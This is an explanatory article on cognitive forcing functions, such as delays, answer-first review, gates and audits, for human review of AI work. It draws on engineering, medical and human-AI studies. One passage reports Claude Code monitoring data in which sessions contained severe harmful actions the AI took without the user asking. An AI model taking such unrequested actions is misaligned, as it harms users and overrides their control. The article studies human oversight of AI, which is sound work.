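# Cognitive forcing functions for human review of AI-generated work

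## What a cognitive forcing function is and where the idea came from

A cognitive forcing function is a step meant to make a person think analytically at the moment of decision. The person must complete the step, or wait through it, before going on. Doctors adopted such steps to guard against hasty diagnoses. Designers of AI tools have since borrowed them because reviewers can approve AI-generated work without reading it.

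For example, when a programmer reviews code written by an AI system, the code usually appears at once, looks tidy, and has an "approve" button beside it. With a forcing function, the screen stays empty until the programmer has typed a list of edge cases, the unusual inputs that tend to break programs, such as an empty file, a negative quantity, or a date of 29 February. Then the code appears, and the programmer can check it against the list.

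People who propose forcing functions for AI review usually mean one of three designs. Software can withhold the AI's output until a person has made a plan, as in the example. It can block submission until the reviewer has recorded certain checks as done. Or an organisation can have someone fully re-examine a random sample of approved items, which is called a random deep audit. The term "forcing function" comes from engineering, where it had a stricter meaning.

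### Engineering: constraints on action

The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman gave the standard account of forcing functions in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), first published in 1988. He describes a forcing function as a physical constraint that keeps one stage from happening if the previous one fails. For example, a car will not start without its key. Safety engineers use three kinds. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order, like the switch that cuts a microwave oven's power when someone opens the door. A lock-in keeps an operation going, like the message that appears when someone tries to close a program with unsaved work. A lockout keeps people away from danger, like the ground-floor gate in many American stairwells, installed because people fleeing a fire tend to run down into the basement and get trapped.

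Accidents prompted some of these devices. Teaching slides in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* describe Audi cars that lurched forwards or backwards in the 1980s as drivers shifted out of "park". Drivers must now press the foot brake before the lever will leave that position, so the safeguard does not depend on their being more careful.

Factories arrived at the same idea under another name. Shigeo Shingo, who formalised it as part of Toyota's production system, liked an example that *A Brief Tutorial* retells. A worker assembles a device with two push buttons, each of which needs a spring underneath, and sometimes forgets a spring. The remedy was to have the worker first count two springs into a small dish, so that a spring left there at the end shows that something has gone wrong. Shingo at first called such devices *bakayoke*, "foolproofing", and later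 *poka-yoke*, "mistake-proofing", which does not imply that the worker is a fool. Shingo, quoted in Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024), dates the change of name to around 1963, when Arakawa Auto Body fitted a device that stopped workers from welding seat parts on backwards.

Mistake-proofing requires somebody to know the right action beforehand, so that a designer can build a constraint around it. This condition matters a good deal for AI review. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter written for health-care staff, borrows Norman's distinction between slips, where the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, and mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. Because the right action must be known, the method works better on slips than on mistakes, and the chapter remarks that "slip-proofing" might have been the better name. It also favors devices that demand the least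 attention and leave the least to the user's discretion. For example, the old 3.5-inch diskette fitted into its drive in only one orientation, and a user who inserted it correctly never noticed the safeguard.

Health authorities rank safety measures on much the same principle. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* puts interlocks and forcing functions among the stronger actions, checklists in the middle and double checks among the weaker. In a related ranking, NCPS, the patient-safety centre of the US veterans' health service, explains that the stronger actions are stronger because they do not rely on anyone's memory or vigilance. Human review of an AI's output is a double check, so by itself it falls among the weaker actions on this scale.

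### Medicine: interrupting a habit of thought

Norman's ideas also reached hospitals. AHRQ PSNet's note on *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), from a US federal agency's patient-safety site, recommends the book as a classic and mentions its forcing functions. But equipment can't prevent every medical error. When a doctor settles too early on the wrong diagnosis, there is no wrong button press or skipped step for a machine to detect.

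The physician Pat Croskerry addressed this kind of error in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians could learn to interrupt them through metacognition, which means watching one's own reasoning as it happens. The paper describes three levels of cognitive forcing strategies: universal, generic and specific. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives examples of the last two. A generic strategy is a question that fits almost any patient, such as which diagnosis the doctor must not miss. A specific strategy applies to one familiar situation. For example, a response team might order the same blood test, heart tracing and chest X-ray for every deteriorating adult with chest pain, whatever the first impression.

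Cognitive forcing is based on dual-process theory, the view that people reach decisions in two ways. System 1, or Type 1, thinking is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and analytical, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, write that fast thinking "generally serves us well" and that nobody could live without it. An expert's quick judgement often draws on thousands of earlier cases. But the same shortcuts fail in predictable ways, even for experts. A cognitive forcing strategy is meant to interrupt fast thinking where it is likely to go wrong, so that analysis can take over. Researchers disagree about how many errors this could prevent. Some in medical education hold that both kinds of thinking produce diagnostic errors, and that part of the problem is missing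 knowledge, which pausing cannot supply.

By 2013, Croskerry and colleagues were using the term "forcing function" for everything from absolute constraints to gentle encouragement. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by accident. Cognitive forcing strategies are much less strict, because clinicians have to internalise the rule and then apply it deliberately. The evidence was limited at the time. Croskerry and colleagues list nine kinds of forcing function in a table and mark four of them "no published examples", including the advice always to rule out the worst case. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that later results in medicine have been mixed.

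In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice and tested it. They define cognitive forcing functions as interventions at the time of decision that disrupt rule-of-thumb reasoning and so bring about analytical thinking. Their examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a request to rule out an alternative explicitly. Croskerry's 2003 strategies were mental steps, which a tired clinician could forget to use. In an AI tool, the software can apply the step every time.

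Holding back the AI's answer also has a precedent in medicine. Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, so that the nurse's impression does not shape their own. Croskerry and colleagues classify this as "exposure control" rather than a forcing function.

### Why thought is harder to force than action

Once the step is in the software, it looks much like one of Norman's interlocks, because the programmer can't get the code without entering a list of edge cases. The resemblance is only partial, since a sensor can detect that a lever is down but can't detect that a person has thought. In the opening example, the software can detect only that the box contains text. A programmer who has done this fifty times can type "empty input, very large input" for any program without having considered the one at hand. Blocked submission has the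 same gap wherever the record of a check is only an attestation, a statement such as a ticked box.

Engineers ran into this problem long before AI. A "dead man's switch" stops a train unless the driver keeps holding down a spring-loaded control, since a driver who collapses should let go. Norman recounts in *The Design of Everyday Things* that some operators tied the control down or put a heavy weight on the pedal, which worked because the switch detected only pressure. Designers responded with controls that require moderate pressure, repeated presses and releases, or replies to queries. These are better evidence that the driver is alert, but they are still indirect.

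Norman concludes from such cases that many people disable forcing functions because they are a nuisance in normal use, and that a good designer keeps the nuisance small without losing the protection. His example is the stairwell gate, which obstructs people just enough to make them notice they are leaving the ground floor, without being so annoying that they prop it open.

A deeper difference comes from the condition on mistake-proofing. The designer of a brake interlock knows the right order of actions in advance. In AI review, nobody knows beforehand whether a given output is right, and if software could determine this, there would be little need for a reviewer. A cognitive forcing function can therefore make the right decision more likely, but it cannot block the wrong one. A reviewer who passes faulty code believing it is sound has also made a mistake in Norman's sense, the kind of error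 that mistake-proofing handles less well.

Cognitive forcing also takes more of the user's time than mistake-proofing does. The diskette's cut-off corner did not slow down a careful user, but a forced pause or a compulsory list takes time on every item, including those where the AI was right and a glance would have been enough. Mistake-proofing is meant to reduce the attention a task needs, whereas cognitive forcing increases it, so an organisation that adopts cognitive forcing and expects it to save effort as mistake-proofing does will probably be disappointed.

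Wan and Bolton (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, distinguish "hard" forcing functions from "soft" ones. A hard forcing function prevents the erroneous action through the system itself. A soft one makes the error less likely, through clearer displays and warnings or through training, rules and enforcement. Hard constraints are more reliable, but they also take away people's freedom to improvise when something happens that the designer did not foresee. Most cognitive forcing functions for AI review combine the two. The greyed-out button is a hard constraint, but it can only encourage the reviewer to think, so making it harder to get past does not by itself improve the thinking.

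Random deep audits fit the definition worst, because they add no step at the moment of decision. The reviewer approves the item, and a second examination comes later or, for most items, never. An audit is a forcing function only in a loose sense. It works through expected accountability, because a reviewer who knows that someone may re-examine an item has a reason to take care with it. That puts audits under rules and enforcement in Wan and Bolton's scheme, among the soft measures. Croskerry and colleagues likewise list personal accountability as a workplace strategy and leave it out of their table of forcing functions. They cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which people who expected to justify their judgements did better than people who thought their answers were anonymous. An audit can therefore change how people review only if they know about it and believe in it, though a secret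 audit can still measure the quality of their reviewing.

### Four measures of a reviewer's work

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or changing AI output that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both words refer to what people do, not how they feel about the system. Someone may distrust an AI system and still accept its work unchecked to save time. Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly, counting only cases where the person would have decided better alone.

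Two rates measure these failures. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. The table gives an invented example in which a reviewer handles 100 items, 80 of which the AI got right.

| | AI output wrong (20 items) | AI output correct (80 items) |
|---|---|---|
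| Reviewer accepts | 8 (overreliance) | 76 |
| Reviewer rejects or changes | 12 (errors caught) | 4 (underreliance) |
| Rate | Catch rate: 12 of 20, or 60% | False override rate: 4 of 80, or 5% |

Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, or a false override rate of zero by approving everything unread. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since approving everything still leaves 80 correct items out of 100.

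Suppose a forcing function makes the reviewer in the table more suspicious. The reviewer now catches 15 of the 20 errors (75%) but also overrides 8 of the 80 correct outputs (10%). Assume, generously, that every caught error gets fixed, and that every false override spoils a good item. The number of items that come out right then falls from 88 of 100 (76 plus 12) to 87 (72 plus 15). If researchers reported only the catch rate, the forcing function would look like a success.

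The sums also depend on each item being clearly right or wrong. This is true of a diagnosis with a known answer, but less so of long texts and programs, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Anyone who measures review of such work first has to decide whether an item is the whole document, a paragraph, or a single claim.

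## Why reviewers approve AI work without checking it

Reviewers often approve AI work that is wrong, even when the error is plainly visible. One large measurement comes from Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI system edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the system must ask before it acts, and the developer approves or refuses each request in a short prompt.

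### What experiments have measured

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic, the tool's maker, ran with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

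Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Repetition is the more obvious cause of this gap, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups are different people, and part of the gap might reflect the kind of tester who gets through 50 prompts.

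Anthropic put the same commands through an automated check, a classifier that blocks destructive or irreversible actions. It blocked 937 of them (89.0%), and its rate stayed flat however long the session ran. It also blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check let through, so on this evidence, adding a human reviewer behind it would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6%).

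These numbers come from a test environment, which limits what they can show. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and developers guarding their own files might look harder. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the automated check the default a week later. The company gives catch rates for the experiment but not false override rates, so we can't tell how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

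Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

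Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a similar weakness in specialists doing a familiar task. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

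| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, says the very experienced group had practiced for more than 15 years on average. Lead author Dratsch called it surprising that the suggestions affected even these readers. All the groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have shown the difference between them.

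In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these figures to hospitals. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the readings, and its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also always had a suggestion in front of them, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and cannot show how well they would have done alone.

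Two smaller experiments did include unaided reading. In the first, which Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. So a reviewer can also err by taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is there. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

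The other, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how an AI's false alarms affected people reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. A study of nine readers is too small to overturn the mammography result, but it is a reason to doubt that experts are always vulnerable to automation bias.

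### Bias or choice

Researchers have offered two explanations for overreliance, and they lead to different remedies.

According to the bias account, an AI suggestion sways people without their noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching for information oneself, and anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to stay close to the first answer seen. In terms of dual-process theory, the reviewer accepts the suggestion through fast thinking and never starts slow thinking. If this is right, reviewers will make mistakes even when they are trying to be careful, and warnings, training or higher stakes will help only a little. Interrupting the reviewer or changing when the suggestion appears should help more.

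*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, mentions work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though they had heard that the system was unreliable. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The half who received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the others. This shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The effect may therefore come from advice in general and have little to do with AI.

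Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to rely on the AI by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. If so, overreliance should fall when checking takes less effort or when the reward for a correct answer is larger. This could also explain why the AI's explanations did not help in earlier experiments, where reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task oneself.

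Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, people who saw only the answer followed wrong ones more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Showing the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, where it saved the most work. The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, and overreliance rose again. An exploratory third study coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15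 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

The other two studies dealt with rewards. In one, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from $0.01 to $0.50. In the other, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more when the explanation made checking easier: about 17 credits in 100 more for help with a medium maze than with an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

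This is good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and rewards, at least in mazes. Its main weakness is that a maze has one right answer, which anyone can verify by tracing a line, and that the explanations exposed every error. Neither is true of a legal brief or a treatment plan. Sánchez suggests that checking takes little effort when an AI flags a spot on an image, because the doctor can look at the spot, but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

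Awareness does not really separate the two accounts, since Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves write that people weigh costs and benefits "subconsciously". The accounts differ over what would change the behaviour. Both processes probably operate, sometimes in the same person. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI over their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. However, the residents could not have reported an influence they did not notice.

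The cost-benefit account seems to better explain cases where a reviewer does not look at all, such as when someone dismisses a permission prompt in a second. The bias account better explains cases where the reviewer looks and still agrees, as the radiologists did, since they had to examine every image to rate it. A forcing function that makes reviewers spend time on an item addresses the first problem, but it may do nothing if they spend that time looking for reasons to agree.

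### When skipping the check pays

A short rule makes the cost-benefit account more precise. A reviewer who cares only about their own time should check an item if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, d is the chance that checking finds the error if there is one, L is what the reviewer loses by missing it, and c is the extra time that checking takes compared with approving at once.

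Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of items (p = 0.02) and a check finds 70% of errors (d = 0.7). A missed error takes the reviewer an hour to repair later (L = 60 minutes), and a check takes five minutes (c = 5). Checking an item saves an expected 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes of repairs. That is less than the five minutes the check takes, so the reviewer saves time on average by skipping it.

Reversing this result would take a large change in any one term. The check would have to take less than 50 seconds, the AI would have to be wrong about 12% of the time, or a missed error would have to set the reviewer back about six hours. Catching more errors would not be enough on its own, because even a check that found every error would save only 1.2 minutes.

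L is the reviewer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. If the organisation loses 50 hours to a missed error, each check is worth 42 minutes to the organisation but still less than one minute to the reviewer. This gap is the best argument for forcing a check. If the hour of repairs were the whole loss, skipping the check would be the right decision for everybody, and a forcing function would waste over four minutes per item.

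The rule also assumes that the reviewer knows p, but people have to guess it from experience. With an error rate of 2%, 36% of reviewers would see no errors in their first 50 items. Those who stop checking also stop finding errors, so they may come to overestimate the AI. This could explain part of the decline that Anthropic measured over long sessions, though habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated prompt, would produce the same pattern. The cost-benefit account also fits another figure from Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans the AI proposes but only 3% of single commands, perhaps because a bad plan would waste more of their time.

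Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing functions as making it take more effort to rely on the AI. This makes c smaller in the rule, because c is the difference in time between checking and not checking. Other designs change the other terms.

| Design | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the AI's suggestion | c falls | The reviewer has to wait anyway, so skipping the check saves less time |
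| Answer-first review (recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's) | c falls, d rises | Much of the work is already done, and the reviewer has an independent answer to compare |
| Questions about the AI's reasoning | d rises | The questions direct attention to places where an error could be |
| Submission gate (a block until the reviewer records stated checks as done) | c falls | Approving without a check becomes slower or impossible |
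| Random deep audit | L rises | Someone may discover a miss, at some cost to the reviewer |
| Planted errors (known mistakes put in to test reviewers) | p rises | The reviewer meets errors more often and expects more of them |

The worked example shows roughly how strong these measures would need to be. A delay would have to take up more than four of the five minutes, and it would help only if the reviewer used the wait to examine the item. A gate that accepts a ticked box lowers c by a few seconds, which is far too little. If auditors re-examine one item in ten and always find the error, the consequence for a reviewer who missed it would have to be worth about 50 hours of their time. Few employers would impose that for one missed error, so audits probably need to cover more items or be combined with another source of motivation, such as professional pride.

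A designer can also make c smaller in two ways, by slowing down skipping or by speeding up checking. Most forcing functions slow down skipping and leave checking as slow as before, so the reviewer's total time goes up. The blue line in the maze made checking faster. Where that is possible, it is the better remedy, because reviewers have less reason to resent it or work around it.

On the bias account, the same designs work for different reasons. Answer-first review helps because the reviewer forms a view before the AI's answer can anchor it, not because it takes more time. An audit should have little effect, because people cannot easily correct an influence they do not notice. Comparing designs therefore also tests the explanations, although most experiments were designed to test whether a design works, not why.

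### More work for each reviewer

So far the rule treats each item separately, but reviewers have a queue. Spending five minutes on one item delays everything behind it by five minutes, so checking causes more total delay when more work is waiting. AI systems have considerably increased the amount of work to review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers was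 only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also contained less, as the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and met the extra demand with approvals alone. But a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer may read a sound change and have nothing to add.

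The reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled pull requests were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. This suggests that volume, more than any special trust in AI, reduced reviewing.

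*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has comparable figures for the public code repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Among pull requests with no trace of AI, the share reviewed by a human held steady at about 80%. The share was typically lower among those with signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

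Code quality did not visibly suffer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, a common sign that faulty code got through, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the assumption that less human review must mean more bad code. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the people who approved silently may never have caught much.

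He et al. cautiously interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. Under the rule, flat reverts are consistent with a low p, which would make the lighter review sensible, but also with losses that come later and affect someone other than the reviewer.

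### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

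None of this applies yet. A 2026 amending regulation (available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand. On the bias account, knowing about the tendency does little to stop it. On the cost-benefit account, a reviewer with a long queue and little to lose will knowingly go on skipping checks. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 allows oversight measures to be built into the system by the provider or left to the organisation that uses it, so either could add a forcing function to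 meet the requirement. But the article does not oblige them to do so, or to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

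## Delaying or hiding the AI's suggestion

The forcing functions that are easiest to add to an existing tool change only the timing of the AI's suggestion. One design shows it after a timed wait, and another hides it until the reviewer clicks a button.

With a timed wait, the reviewer opens an item, such as a scan or a loan application, and can study it immediately. The screen shows a message that the system is working until, after a fixed time, the AI's suggestion appears and the reviewer decides. The designer assumes that the reviewer will use the wait to form a hypothesis and then check the suggestion against it, but the software can't detect whether the reviewer does this or reads email and accepts whatever appears.

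The design also needs something the reviewer can examine before seeing the AI's output. A radiologist has the scan, but when the output is the thing being reviewed, as with a generated program, the reviewer has only the original request until the output appears. They can plan what good output would contain, but they can't start checking it.

When the AI's suggestion is available on request, the reviewer sees the item and a button, and can decide alone or press the button to see the suggestion first. The design assumes that people read advice more closely when they have asked for it. Buçinca and colleagues add that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. They call the design a light form of forcing, and it is very weak, because a reviewer can press the button before looking at each item, which adds only one click to the ordinary interface. A confident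 reviewer may also never press the button, and so miss advice that would have corrected them.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested both designs and a version of answer-first review on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from one list of about ten and its replacement from another. Someone guessing would remove the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

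The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, which was low in them. A participant could notice this by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients, for example if rice was on the plate but not on the list.

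| Design | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two menus |
| Explanation | The AI's list of ingredients and its four best replacements, each with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The same as "explanation", but only after clicking a button |
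| Update (forcing) | No AI until the participant had answered, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change the answer |
| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation |

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers recruited 260 people and analysed data from 199, after excluding 49 who had repeatedly removed ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not cover.

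The main analysis pools the three forcing designs and compares them with the two explanation designs.

| Share of decisions | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI wrong:* removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| *AI wrong:* removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| *AI wrong:* removed some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| *AI wrong:* made the best choice both times | 18% | 3% | 9% |
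| *All meals:* removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| *All meals:* made the best choice both times | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When participants chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced overreliance, and correct answers replaced the AI's wrong suggestions. The share of other wrong ingredients hardly changed, so participants were not just rejecting more suggestions at random. However, people without AI still did far better on the same meals. When the AI was wrong, the explanation group scored 41 percentage points lower than people working alone, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. When both choices in the task were counted, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

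Accuracy over all meals did not improve either. A quarter of the scored meals had a wrong suggestion. On the rest, the averages imply that participants removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the explanation designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Per 100 meals, forcing therefore produced nearly five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and nearly four fewer where it was right. This is a rough calculation from averages that are uncertain by two or three points, so the loss may not be real. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing less reliance on both correct and wrong suggestions. If the same rates of gain and loss held elsewhere, forcing would lower total accuracy wherever the AI was wrong on fewer than about one item in five.

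The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. The main result is for the three designs combined, and much of the gain may have come from the one that made people commit to an answer of their own. The experiment doesn't show what a 30-second wait or a button achieves alone, so it gives only limited support for adding either to a review tool.

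The three designs changed when the suggestion appeared or what people had to do to see it, and none required people to give reasons. Later descriptions sometimes make the designs sound more demanding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, attributes the reduction in overreliance to requiring people to consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong, which none of the designs did.

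### Who gained, and how they rated the designs

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that helped them most, and they report this trade-off. The average ratings, on five-point scales, only partly support it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task equally difficult with both.

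The evidence for a trade-off comes more from correlations. People who did well when the AI's suggestion was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But this could happen with any design, since a person who notices the AI's mistakes will do better on those items and also has a reason to trust it less.

The researchers also asked whether forcing helps everyone. They used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into two groups at the median score.

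| | High need for cognition: explanation | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanation | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI wrong:* removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| *AI wrong:* removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| *AI wrong:* made the best choice both times | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

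Both groups got significantly better at choosing what to remove, by 21 and 17 points, but only the high group improved significantly on the two choices together. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others.

That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers tested each group separately, but a significant gain in one group alongside a non-significant gain in the other does not show that the gains differ. The two groups' gains were close on the choice of what to remove. The low group agreed with wrong suggestions less often, but it more often picked some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time with the explanation designs, against 16% for the high group), so its lower agreement isn't a sign of better judgement.

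The group with high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs, even though it gained at least as much from them. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might therefore accept stricter designs and benefit from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* builds on this finding by using need for cognition as one of the traits by which software might adjust its help to each person.

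These results come from one low-stakes task, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. They expected similar results in other settings because earlier research had found that even experts making critical decisions rely on rules of thumb, but they did not test that expectation.

### How people spend a wait

A precursor to the "wait" design appears in Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, which varied only how quickly an algorithm gave its advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". The delay therefore helped people tell good advice from bad, rather than just making them suspicious of all of it. The effect was weaker for bad advice, where reviewers most need help. Although the tasks were simple, Park and colleagues had more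 serious uses in mind, such as parole decisions.

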